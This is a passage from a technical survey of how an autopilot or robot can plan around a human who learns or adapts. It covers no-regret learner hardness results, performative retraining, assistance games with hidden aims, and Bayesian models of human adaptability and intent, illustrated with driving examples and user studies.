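Two plans for 300 trips with η = 0.1 each use the slow lane 100 times and the fast lane 200 times, but in a different order. The first repeats the pattern slow, fast, fast. This keeps D close to zero, so the driver overrides nearly half the time and the average reward is 6.48. The second takes all the slow trips first, which gives sitting still a lead of 200, and the fast trips then use up that lead. The driver overrides about ten times in total and the average reward is 8.51. Because the order of the trips affects the reward, the autopilot has to plan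 the whole sequence.

This particular driver is still easy to plan for. The autopilot only needs to track the number of trips so far and how many of them used the fast lane. Over 300 trips, that makes about 45,000 combinations, and a backward pass can cover them all. But with ten manoeuvres and 10,000 trips, there are about 3 × 10^30 possible tallies of how often each manoeuvre was used after the last trip alone, too many for a backward pass to cover.

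Assos and colleagues prove that this growth can't be avoided in general. Unless P = NP, no planner whose running time is polynomial in T can guarantee a total reward within cT of the best sequence, where c is a positive constant and lower-order terms are ignored. This holds even if each side has at most T^β actions, for any fixed β above 0. In each round, both sides choose one action simultaneously, and the planner knows both sides' rewards and the learning rule. The difficulty comes entirely from how each round affects later ones, and doesn't require a road with many states.

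The reduction starts from a version of the travelling salesman problem. Every road between two cities is worth 1 or 2, and the task is to find the round trip through all the cities whose roads have the highest total value. Even getting within about 0.1% of the highest total is NP-hard. In the game, each of the planner's actions stands for a road from one city to another.

- Playing the same road about k times makes the learner favour it. The planner then collects the value of that road by playing one that starts where it ends.
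- The learner also has two guard actions for each city, one for roads leading in and one for roads leading out. They start far behind, but they gain twice as fast as the ordinary actions whenever the planner plays such a road.
- If the planner plays roads into or out of one city much more than k times, a guard action takes the lead, and the planner earns almost nothing from then on.

A profitable plan must therefore visit the cities one after another. Its total reward is roughly k times the value of a round trip, so a nearly optimal plan would give a nearly optimal round trip.

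This proof leaves open whether an efficient planner could always get 99% of the best reward. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) gives a stronger result. Its proof starts from the problem of finding a large set of points in a network with no two linked. The planner first "activates" a point, which builds up the learner's preference for one response, and then "harvests" the reward until that preference is gone. Alarm actions keep a permanent count of the activations, and activating two linked points makes an alarm score higher than the response that gives the planner its reward. The constants in the proof imply that an efficient planner can't guarantee even 30% of the best total.

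The result covers a broad class of learners called mean-based, which rarely use a response once its running total falls far enough behind another's. It also holds if the planner can randomise in every round. Both hardness results are about specially constructed games, and several restrictions make the problem easy.

One easy case is a shared reward, where the driver evaluates responses by the same rewards as the autopilot and has correct beliefs about what each response would have earned. The autopilot can then play its part of the jointly best pair on every trip. A driver with low regret earns nearly as much as they would have by playing the other part, and so does the autopilot, because the reward is shared. The problem is hard only when the driver evaluates responses differently, for instance by continuing to value the fast lane at 3 however often it earns 10.

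Planning is also easy when the planner's and learner's rewards are exactly opposed, though that case has little to do with sharing a car. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the planner can play the best reply to the learner's current behaviour each round, and that the planner's shortfall is then at most the learner's regret.

A more sophisticated learner can be easier to plan for than a simple one. Some learners have no swap regret, meaning they couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one response with another. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, earlier work shows that a planner can't earn much more from such a learner than from the best commitment in a single round. The small linear programs from the section on best-responding drivers find that commitment in polynomial time. A planner can sometimes earn considerably more from mean-based learners, but the problem is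 hard because the planner must find the best way to do so.

### Retraining until the policy is stable

A simpler approach is to find the best policy for the driver's present behaviour, use it until that behaviour changes, and then train again, without modelling how the driver learns. *Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the theory of this process for systems whose predictions change the data they predict. Mandal and colleagues extended it to MDPs whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy in use.

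A policy is performatively stable if it is the best policy for the driver behaviour it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy yields more reward once the driver has reacted to it. On the two-lane road, q = 2/3 is stable and q = 1/3 is optimal.

Retraining may not even reach the stable policy, as the earlier swings between the two lanes showed. Mandal and colleagues damp these swings by regularisation, which here means subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. On the two-lane road the penalty is (λ/2)(q² + (1 − q)²), where λ sets its strength. Given the driver's current p, the retrained policy is

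q = 1/2 + (2 − 3p)/λ,

cut off at 0 and 1. Since p then moves to match q, each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by 3/λ and reverses its direction. The swings die out if λ is above 3 and grow if it is below 3.

| λ | Where retraining leads | Average reward, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | alternating between q = 1 and q = 0 | 5 |
| 4 | q ≈ 0.57 | 6.33 |
| 12 | q ≈ 0.53 | 6.43 |
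| very large | q close to 0.5 | 6.5 |

The reward rises with λ only because an even split between the lanes happens to be closer to 1/3 than the original stable point. If the optimal policy used one lane nearly all the time, a large penalty would lower the reward.

The general theorem guarantees convergence if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where ε_r and ε_p limit how strongly the rewards and the transitions react to a change of policy. Once this holds comfortably, retraining gets close to the stable policy quickly. The required penalty can be absurdly large, however. For 100 states, γ = 0.95, ε_r = 0 and ε_p = 0.01, λ has to be about 10 billion, while the total reward of a trip with rewards between 0 and 1 is at most 20. The autopilot would in effect ignore the reward and spread its behaviour as evenly as the road allows. The condition is probably much stricter than necessary,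 since λ = 1 was enough in the grid simulation by Mandal and colleagues unless the overriding programs reacted very sharply.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the convergence result to linear MDPs, a standard model of MDPs with very many states. The method still converges to a stable policy for the regularised problem.

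The penalty can be unnecessary when the driver reacts weakly. If p is only half of q, the driver overrides half the time when the autopilot always uses the fast lane. The fast lane is then worth 7 and the slow lane 6, so plain retraining immediately settles on always using the fast lane. This policy is stable but still not optimal, because q = 2/3 would earn 7.33.

Drivers may also react strongly but gradually. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new behaviour depend on both the current policy and the previous behaviour. Suppose that after each retraining the driver's p moves only a fifth of the way towards q. Because this slowness provides most of the damping, retraining on the two-lane road then converges for any λ above 1/3, whereas it needs a λ above 3 if the driver adjusts at once.

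Rank and colleagues prove that retraining at every round converges in this setting with a strong enough penalty, and they compare it with two alternatives. Delayed retraining keeps the same policy in use until the driver has had time to settle. Mixed delayed retraining does the same but also learns from the data it collects while waiting. The theoretical bounds are generally better for the methods that wait, particularly when the driver's behaviour depends only weakly on the current policy. In the simulations, the mixed method converged faster than the other two and found better policies. But waiting doesn't always help. On the two-lane road, it gives the driver time to adjust completely, so λ has to be above 3 again.

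None of these retraining methods is designed to reach q = 1/3 because, as Chen and Huang point out, each step optimises against fixed driver behaviour without accounting for how that behaviour depends on the policy. At q = p = 2/3, a small increase in q gains nothing directly, but it also raises p, and the autopilot loses four times the increase in q through the extra overrides. An autopilot that took this into account would use the fast lane less often, reducing q until it reached 1/3. At that point, a small increase in q would gain twice its size directly and lose the same amount through extra overrides.

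## A driver whose aims the autopilot cannot observe

In the models so far, the autopilot knew what makes a trip good, so it could compute the jointly best pair of policies. But a driver may be late for a train on one trip and have a sleeping child in the back on the next, and the autopilot may be unable to tell which. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward that depends on the person's aim, which only the person knows.

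*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) studies a version with many rounds in which both parties learn. The paper is about assistance in general, and the driving examples below only illustrate it.

### One signal per trip

In this model, each trip is one round. The driver has an aim for the trip and gives a signal, such as pressing one of two buttons on the steering wheel. The autopilot observes the signal but not the aim, and picks a manoeuvre. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, which depends on the aim, the signal and the manoeuvre. A signal can also be an action with effects of its own, like pulling away hard.

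The driver's aims can change from trip to trip in any pattern, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before the first trip. After each trip, the driver can work out what every other choice would have earned, while the autopilot learns only the reward it received.

The driver's policy δ assigns a signal to each aim, and the autopilot's policy π assigns a manoeuvre to each signal. Write r_t(π, δ) for the reward these policies would earn on trip t. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by what they call assistance regret:

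α · max over π, δ of Σ_t r_t(π, δ) − Σ_t r_t(π_t, δ_t),

where π_t and δ_t are the policies the two actually used, and α is the share of the best total that they aim for. Ordinary regret holds the driver's behaviour as it was. Assistance regret compares the pair with the best they could have done together, including with a different set of signals.

### Six aims and two buttons

Suppose there are six equally common aims and three manoeuvres. A trip earns 1 if the manoeuvre suits the aim and 0 if it doesn't, and the buttons have no effect of their own.

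| Manoeuvre | Aims it suits |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

With two buttons, the autopilot can use only two of the manoeuvres. A greedy planner first takes A, which suits four aims, and then B or C, which adds one more, for a total of five. The best choice is B and C, which together suit all six aims.

The driver and the autopilot can also get stuck serving only five of the six aims, unable to improve unless both change. Suppose the driver presses the first button for aims 1 to 4 and the second for aims 5 and 6, and the autopilot responds to the first with A and the second with B. The driver can't gain by pressing different buttons, because neither manoeuvre suits aim 6. The autopilot can't gain either, because changing its response to the first button would lose at least two aims, and switching the second from B to C would gain aim 6 but lose aim 5. Neither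 has any ordinary regret, yet they lose one trip in six compared with the best pair of policies.

Here we can check all nine autopilot policies by hand. The driver's best reply to each policy is to press, for every aim, a button whose manoeuvre suits that aim. But with 20 buttons and 100 manoeuvres, there would be 100^20, or 10^40, policies.

### Why efficient methods stop at 63%

Choosing the manoeuvres is a case of the maximum coverage problem, which is to pick k sets from a list so that together they contain as many elements as possible. Any coverage problem becomes an assistance game if the elements are aims, the sets are manoeuvres, and k is the number of signals. In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that, for any small positive number ε, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances where some k sets cover every element from instances where no k sets cover more than a share 1 − 1/e + ε of the elements.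 The value of 1 − 1/e is about 63%.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to show a limit on learning. Suppose the driver and the autopilot both ran efficient algorithms whose assistance regret, for some α above 63%, grew sublinearly with the number of trips and at most polynomially with the numbers of aims, signals and manoeuvres. Suppose also that they played a game that encodes a coverage problem, with each trip's aim drawn at random. If some k sets cover everything, then after polynomially many trips there is a fair chance that at least one pair of policies they tried serves clearly more than 63% of the aims. A computer can check this by counting the aims each pair serves. If no k sets cover that much, no pair of policies can pass this check.

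This would be a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem, one that never wrongly answers "yes". RP is the class of problems with such algorithms, so the theorem holds unless RP = NP. That condition is equivalent to the one in Brown's theorem about abruptly changing transitions.

Commitment was NP-hard because the driver disagreed with the autopilot about the road. Here the two agree about everything, but the problem is still NP-hard, even if a single planner writes both policies and knows how common each aim is. The difficulty is in designing a good code with fewer signals than aims. The problem is easy if signals carry no penalty and there is one for every aim. It is also easy when the number of signals is small and fixed, because the planner can try every autopilot policy. With three buttons and 50 manoeuvres, there are only 125,000.

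*Online Two-Stage Submodular Maximization* (2025) gives the general reason for setting α below 1 in problems like this. When finding the best choice is NP-hard even with all the data available, achieving sublinear regret at α = 1 would amount to solving the problem in polynomial time. The regret therefore compares the learner with what an efficient approximation algorithm could have achieved.

A target of 63% can be easy to meet. In the six-aim example, it comes to 3.8 aims, and an autopilot that ignores the buttons and always chooses A already serves four.

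### Diminishing returns

An efficient method can reach 63% because manoeuvres have diminishing returns. Adding C to an empty list serves three aims, but adding it to a list that already contains A serves only one additional aim. Functions with diminishing returns are called submodular, meaning that an item never adds more value to a list than to a shorter list contained in it.

Diminishing returns limit how badly the greedy planner can do. If the planner has k picks, then at any stage adding all k manoeuvres from the optimal list to its own would close the gap to the optimum, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy pick does at least as well. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the optimum, which is 1/4 for two picks and rises towards 1/e, about 37%, as k grows. With two buttons, the greedy planner is therefore guaranteed at least 75% of the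 optimum, and in the example it got 83%.

This argument requires that any signal can be paired equally well with any manoeuvre. Suppose the signals are pulling away hard and pulling away gently, and only three combinations earn any reward. Manoeuvre A after the hard signal suits aim 1, manoeuvre B after the hard signal suits aim 2, and A after the gentle signal suits aim 1. A greedy planner might start by assigning A to the hard signal. The gentle signal then adds nothing, so the plan serves only aim 1, whereas assigning B to the hard signal and A to the gentle one would serve both aims.

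Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this loss with a method from *Online Submodular Maximization via Online Convex Optimization* (2023), which first allows fractional plans and then rounds them. In the six-aim example, a fractional plan might give each button half of B and half of C. The relaxed score counts an aim as fully served once the fractions that suit it add up to 1, so this plan scores six. One simple way to round the plan is to toss a coin for each button. An aim then goes unserved only if both tosses give the wrong manoeuvre. This happens with probability 1/4, so the rounded plan serves 4.5 aims on average. With k signals that each have a 1/k chance of serving an aim, the probability of missing it is (1 − 1/k)^k, the same expression as before.

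The relaxed score is concave, so it has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck, and standard online methods can learn a good fractional plan with regret of order √T. Rounding that plan then keeps at least 63% of the relaxed score.

### A driver who seldom switches and an autopilot that keeps up

The autopilot can't run this method because it can't observe the driver's aims. In the scheme of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the driver runs it on the aims of past trips, obtains a plan for both parties, and follows the driver's half. The autopilot has to learn its own half from the rewards alone. It keeps a separate learner for each signal to find which manoeuvre to use after that signal, and it needs no information about what the signals mean or how the reward depends on the aim.

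The total loss is at most the regret of the driver's planning method, plus the loss while the autopilot catches up after each plan change, plus a small term for the chance of unusually many changes. The driver should therefore change plans rarely. The scheme uses an online method that rarely changes its fractional plan, and it rounds that plan with the same random numbers on every trip, so the signals change only when the fractional plan does. The number of plan changes is then of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

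The autopilot's learners have low tracking regret, which means their regret is low even against a comparison policy that switches a few times. If the plan stays the same within each of p stretches of trips, their regret is of order √(pT). With p about √T, this is T^(3/4), the rate in the main theorem.

A pre-agreed code improves the rate to √T, again up to logarithms. Before the first trip, the driver and the autopilot share a random sequence of signals. When the plan changes, the driver sends that sequence as an alert and then spells out the autopilot's new policy. With two buttons, three manoeuvres and 10,000 trips, the alert takes 27 trips and the policy takes 4. The buttons carry no information about the driver's aims during those 31 trips, but the autopilot then has its new policy without experimenting. The chance that the driver ever sends the alert by accident is at most 1 in 10,000.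 No method can beat √T, and whether any method can reach it without the agreed code is an open question.

These rates give a useful bound only after many trips. For two buttons and three manoeuvres, ignoring constant factors, the T^(3/4) bound does not drop below the greatest possible loss until well over a billion trips, compared with about four million with the agreed code.

### Aims that depend on earlier trips

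The guarantee requires that the driver's aims don't depend on what happened on earlier trips. A driver who hurries because the autopilot made them late yesterday violates this condition, as does one who asks for a gentler ride after a rough one. In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show how bad the outcome can be if an opponent picks each aim after watching all previous trips.

In one example, there are three aims, two buttons and a different manoeuvre for each aim. In hindsight, some pair of policies serves the two most common aims, and so succeeds on at least two-thirds of trips. But before every trip, the driver and the autopilot have at most a 1/2 chance of serving at least one of the aims. To serve an aim with a higher probability, they need a button after which the autopilot picks that aim's manoeuvre more than half the time. Each button can do this for only one aim, so two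 buttons can't do it for all three. The opponent always picks an aim that is served with probability at most 1/2, so the pair's average success rate is at least 1/6 below that of the best policies in hindsight, however long they learn and however much computing power they have.

The appendix states this for α = 1. With three aims, a target of 63% would still be achievable, because 63% of two thirds is below 1/2. With five aims and four buttons, however, the best pair succeeds on at least 80% of trips, and 63% of that is just above 1/2, so the same argument rules out even this weaker guarantee.

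The proof relies on the driver and the autopilot making their random choices separately. If they shared a coin toss that the opponent couldn't see, they could leave out a different aim at random on each trip, and the argument would fail. A real driver's aims also don't follow the worst possible pattern. The result shows that the guarantee needs some limit on how aims react to past trips, but not whether a milder limit would be enough.

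### What the driver has to do

The 63% guarantee depends on the driver running a prescribed algorithm. The driver has to remember the aims of all past trips, update a fractional plan by sampling from a complicated distribution, and translate the result into signals. Nobody could do this while driving. A phone could do it if the driver entered the aim before each trip, but the phone could then send the aim directly to the autopilot, so coded signals would be unnecessary.

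*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) says that work in this field usually assumes people behave nearly optimally, based on preferences that don't change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the preferences change but require more of the person. The 2019 paper studies people who are still learning what they want, and finds that someone who learns better alone isn't necessarily a better partner for the robot. Some ways of learning do badly alone but reveal so much to the robot that the pair does well.

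The autopilot's half of the scheme is more robust. Whatever code the driver uses, if the driver changes it only p times, the autopilot's learners still do nearly as well as the best reply to each code would have done given the same signals from the driver. But if the driver sticks to a poor code, such as the one that serves five of six aims, neither the driver nor the autopilot can do better than that code allows.

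The autopilot also has to observe the reward after every trip. A car can measure how long a trip took, but it would have to ask the driver whether the child stayed asleep.

### Several decisions in one trip

The model does not represent the road. Each round consists of one signal and one manoeuvre, and nothing carries over to the next round, so the model suits a driving style chosen at the start of a trip better than the interventions in earlier sections. The driver acts first and cannot override the autopilot.

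*A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (Fern and Tadepalli, 2010) uses a model with state, in which a person and an assistant take turns to act. The person has one hidden aim for the whole episode and follows a known, fixed policy for pursuing it. Even with this fixed policy and a world that responds deterministically to actions, deciding whether the assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In the paper's hard instances, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the aim until it is too late for the assistant to help.

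Some assistants only offer help, which the person accepts if it fits their aim and ignores without penalty if it doesn't. Finding the optimal policy for such an assistant is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule comes close to optimal. At each step, the assistant offers the action that suits the largest share of the aims still possible, weighted by how likely each was at the start. If the person refuses and does something else, their aim must be one that suits their action but not the offer. Together, those aims can't have been more likely than the ones that suited the offer, or the assistant would have offered the other action. Each refusal therefore at least halves the total starting probability of the aims still possible. With six equally likely aims, the person can refuse at most twice, and with 1,000, at most nine times.

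A lane change suggested on a dashboard display might meet these conditions, but a lane change that the driver has to override does not, because overriding it lowers the payoff.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) find another easy case by letting the person's actions serve as signals. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes from blocks. The first shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block at the side, which suits both shapes. A robot that takes this move literally reasons that someone building the second shape would have made it half the time. If the robot started with a 20% belief in the first shape, its belief rises to only 33%, so it puts its own block on top, which is wrong if the person wanted the first shape.

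A robot that expects to be taught, by contrast, concludes that a block at the side must mean the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have made that clear by placing the top block first. Signalling this way doesn't hurt the result, since the order of the blocks doesn't matter. When every aim has its own signal of this kind, their algorithm finds the best joint behaviour about as fast as if the robot knew the aim. They leave open the case where one signal has to serve several aims, which is what makes the coverage problem hard.

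When signals remain ambiguous, the autopilot should take all the possible aims into account. If a button leaves it with a 40% belief in aim 5 and 30% each in aims 3 and 6, choosing B to suit the most likely aim is right 40% of the time, while C suits both other aims and is right 60% of the time. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) uses this approach in a system that adjusts how much it helps according to its whole belief about the user's goal, and trains the belief and the assistance together.

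When there are very many possible aims, practical systems give up guarantees altogether. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. There were more than 10^400 possible designs, and only the human player could see the right one. A neural network predicts the design and the player's next actions, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions. In simulation, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the simulated player's building actions from 245 to 179. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation.

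Laidlaw and colleagues trained the assistant with a fixed model of the player, which they built from 18 recorded sessions with five people. In the study with real players, each participant built one house with the assistant, so they had little time to adapt to it.

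## A driver described by a few hidden variables

A driver's behaviour can reveal both what the driver wants and how the driver responds to the autopilot. Researchers who study human-robot teams often summarise this response in one or two hidden numbers, such as the person's trust in the machine or willingness to go along with it. The machine assigns a probability to each possible value, updates these probabilities after each of the person's actions, and accounts for the remaining uncertainty when it plans.

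### Adaptability and a short memory

*Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) presents such a model for a robot and a person carrying a table through a door. The pair can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which gives its sensor a clear view, or so that the robot faces away. The person doesn't know about the sensor and may prefer that the robot face away. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

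Each way of doing the task is called a mode. The bounded-memory adaptation model describes what the person does at each step:

1. The person looks back over the last k steps and notes which mode they followed most often, and which mode the robot followed most often.
2. If the two modes differ, the person switches to the robot's mode with probability α and keeps their own with probability 1 − α.

The number α is the person's adaptability, which ranges from 0 for someone who never gives way to 1 for someone who always does. The robot has the rule for how α affects the person's behavior, but not the value of α.

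This person reacts to what the robot has recently done, not to what it plans to do later, so the difficulty with a best-responding driver doesn't arise. The person's behaviour changes according to a fixed rule. If α were known, adding the last k steps to the state would therefore give an ordinary MDP, which the backward pass would solve.

When α is unknown, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which the planner can't see the whole state. It plans from a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the hidden part. Nikolaidis and colleagues allow five values of α (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), so the belief consists of five probabilities.

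### One belief update

Suppose the autopilot on the two-lane road prefers the fast lane, worth 10, and the driver prefers the slow lane, worth 6. Each time the autopilot tries to change lanes, the driver either accepts or holds the car in the slow lane. The driver remembers one step, and the five values of α start out equally likely.

A driver with adaptability α refuses with probability 1 − α. After one refusal, the autopilot multiplies each starting probability of 0.2 by 1 − α, which gives 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. These add up to 0.5, so it divides each by 0.5 to make them sum to 1. After an acceptance, it would multiply by α instead.

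| α | At the start | After one refusal | After two refusals | After a refusal, then an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average α | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

The average α is the probability that the driver would accept another attempt. If each attempt carries a penalty of 0.8 for delay and annoyance, another is worth making when 4 times the average α exceeds 0.8, which means the average must be above 0.2. The autopilot should therefore try twice and then stay in the slow lane. Each further refusal would lower the average, so there is no point in trying again later.

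This plan earns 7.3 on average, compared with 6 for giving in immediately. An autopilot that knew α from the start would average about 7.87, because it would give in immediately to a driver with α = 0 and keep trying with all other drivers.

### Why the calculation stays small

Exact planning under partial observation is PSPACE-hard in general, as it was for Fern and Tadepalli's assistant. Each action and observation can lead to a new belief, so the number of beliefs to evaluate can multiply at every step.

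The lane-change example avoids this growth because, with a constant α, the belief depends only on how many times the driver has accepted and refused. A trip with up to 100 attempts has at most 5,151 possible pairs of counts, and a backward pass can cover them all. This shortcut fails if α drifts during the trip, since recent refusals then matter more than old ones.

A short memory also keeps the number of possible histories small. Nikolaidis and colleagues used k = 3, which gave 734 combinations of table position and recent history. Multiplying by the five values of α gives 3,670 states. They solved the problem with SARSOP, an approximate method that concentrates on the beliefs a good policy is likely to reach and can handle hundreds of thousands of states in problems of this type. The resulting policy is close to optimal for people who follow the model, but there is no such guarantee for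 other people.

### Testing the model on people

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their robot online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table's starting position made the worse goal look closer, and the researchers excluded anyone who still preferred the robot's goal. One group worked with a robot that planned with the model, and another with a robot that always worked toward the better goal. A third group swapped roles with the robot during training, and the robot then followed the preference they had shown.

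In the first group, 57% of participants reached the better goal, compared with 26% of those who had swapped roles. Everyone who worked with the insistent robot switched, because there was no other way to finish. Participants rated the robot with the model more trustworthy than the insistent one, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and they weren't significantly more satisfied with it.

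Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, then tried a task where a person uses a joystick to guide a robot arm to one of two bottles. Only the robot's commands move the arm, so a robot rewarded for the task alone would ignore the joystick. To prevent this, the researchers subtract up to 0.32 from the reward for each step on which the robot appears to be heading for a different bottle from the person. The better bottle is worth 11 and the other 10, so three steps at the full penalty cancel nearly all the gain from reaching the better one. Besides α, the person's goal is also hidden, because pushing the joystick forward could suit either bottle. The whole model has 520 states.

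The researchers gave 51 people three trials each and set the robot's preferred bottle to the one the participant hadn't chosen. By the last trial, 9 of the 16 people working with this robot had switched to its bottle. When the robot followed the person's preference, only 2 of 17 switched at any point. Trust didn't differ significantly between these two groups, but was lower in a third group whose robot always went for the better bottle. However, the researchers report warning only the first two groups that the robot had a mind of its own and might not follow their inputs, so some of the third group's distrust may have come from surprise.

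### Racing with simulated drivers

A rule like the one for α is harder to write down for a fast car, where the driver's steering and speed change continuously. DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (*Dreaming to Assist*, 2024) instead trained an assistant for high-speed racing on a population of simulated drivers. The hidden variable is the driver's intent. In one set of experiments, the driver wants either to overtake an opponent or to stay behind, and in another, the driver wants to keep to the opponent's left or right.

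The researchers first use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to train drivers for each intent. They save copies at different points during training, using the less-trained ones to represent less skilled drivers. They then freeze all the copies and train the assistant with a randomly chosen one on each run. The assistant adds its steering and acceleration to the driver's, within the limits of the car's controls.

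The assistant learns a world model, a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards from a summary of what has happened so far. It also learns to predict the driver's intent, using the true intents as labels. Its reward has three parts: a reward for driving well, a penalty for the size of its interventions, and the reward that an expert driver with the inferred intent would expect in the same situation. The last part encourages the assistant to help drivers stay behind if they want to, rather than push every driver to overtake.

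DeCastro and colleagues tested the assistant in a driving simulator on a 960-metre section with hairpin bends and a 370-metre straight. They compared it with an assistant that uses a similar world model but doesn't infer intent. These are the average changes for five imperfect simulated drivers of each type, relative to driving alone. The driver's own score is the total reward under that driver's objective.

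| Section and intent | Progress with intent inference | Progress without it | Driver's own score with intent inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairpin, overtake | +72 m | −11 m | −1.2 |
| Hairpin, stay behind | +61 m | −21 m | +0.8 |
| Hairpin, left | +55 m | +22 m | +1.4 |
| Hairpin, right | +27 m | +10 m | +2.2 |
| Straight, overtake | +6 m | −1 m | −0.4 |
| Straight, stay behind | +58 m | −6 m | −0.1 |
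| Straight, left | +5 m | +11 m | +0.1 |
| Straight, right | −1 m | −1 m | −2.8 |

Inferring intent clearly helped drivers get further through the hairpins. The evidence that it helped them do what they wanted is weaker. Their own scores rose in only four of the eight cases, and the results varied widely between drivers. On the hairpin section, the assistant also made nearly perfect overtaking drivers worse in progress, speed and collisions.

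Recognising the intent wasn't enough by itself. A simpler assistant without the world model identified intents about as accurately during training, yet it often steered the car off the track.

The paper reports no trial of the assistant with human drivers, which DeCastro and colleagues list as future work. The 48 participants drove the simulator so that the researchers could see what people try to do in a race. They tried to overtake in 89% of trials and succeeded in 70%, which suggests there is room for help. But only 6 of the 48 showed a statistically significant preference for passing on one side. Each person drove only eleven trials, so the statistical test could easily have missed weaker preferences, but the simulated "left" and "right" drivers are probably more consistent than most people.

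The simulated drivers differ from one another, but they don't adapt to the assistant. They were trained without one and their policies are frozen, though they can react to what the car does during a run. Each is a fixed driver, as defined earlier, so the assistant only has to work out which one it has. A person might learn to brake later because the assistant usually corrects the mistake, and the training doesn't prepare the assistant for that.

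In one additional test, the researchers did change the driver partway through a run, switching to one with the opposite intent. The assistant's accuracy in recognising the intent fell sharply, then returned to about 90% within 4 to 8 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 110 to 220 metres in that time. The assistant's training had also included the new intent.

### Hidden variables that drift

If the autopilot assumes α is constant, its belief about α can change very slowly. Suppose a driver accepts 50 lane changes, has a near miss, and refuses every attempt from then on. The first refusal rules out α = 1, leaving 0.75 as the most likely value. 0.5 becomes more likely than 0.75 only after 30 refusals.

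The usual remedy is to give older observations less weight. If the autopilot reduces the weight of all earlier observations by 10% each time it makes a new one, five refusals are enough. But its belief is then never based on more than the equivalent of ten observations, however long the driver has behaved consistently. Choosing how quickly to reduce the weights is much like choosing the window length for a slowly changing driver.

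Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, use this kind of forgetting. They prepare a small set of possible human policies in advance. The first ignores the robot, and each later one is a best response to a robot that has best-responded to the previous human policy. Each calculation treats the other party as fixed, which avoids the hard problem of planning for someone who responds to the robot's policy. During the task, the robot compares the system's motion with what each human policy would have produced, and acts on the average human input it expects. In simulations of a standard control problem and a two-dimensional robot arm, this did better on the control objective than relying on the most likely policy alone. The study had no human participants.

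In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected data from 41 people in a full-size driving simulator. Participants had to take over from the automation at 100 km/h to avoid roadworks, in some cases after watching a video or playing a phone game. The driver model has four hidden variables: two for errors in judging distance, one for fear of rapidly approaching objects, and one for reaction delay. All four can change from moment to moment. The system keeps many guesses at their values, simulates the driver under each, and gives more weight to the guesses that match the actual driving.

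This model detected more of the hazardous takeovers, and detected them earlier, than versions that didn't adapt. Its estimates also changed in line with participants' eye movements, so they probably reflect something about the drivers' state beyond a good fit to the steering data. The model predicts what the driver will do but does not specify how the car should plan its help.

In other models, the machine's actions change the hidden variable. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) chooses routes using a partially observable MDP in which the driver's trust is the hidden variable. Trust may rise when the driver leaves the car in control and sees it handle an incident safely, and a driver with more trust is less likely to take over next time. A planner with this model could therefore have a reason to choose an easy route first. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation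 in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) models people as learning from experience how good their options are. In one version, trying an option teaches a person about that option only, so a driver who accepts a fast-lane trip learns nothing about how the autopilot handles junctions. In another version, trying one option can teach the person about all of them.

Assistance can also change the driver's skill. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) tested a racing assistant designed to help people learn while keeping them safe, and compared their unassisted driving before and after practice. They improved more than people who had practised with ordinary blended control. Their gains in lap time were about five times as large, a statistically significant difference. Training only with frozen drivers doesn't teach an assistant to account for this effect, because those drivers' skill never changes.

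### Changes that the model leaves out

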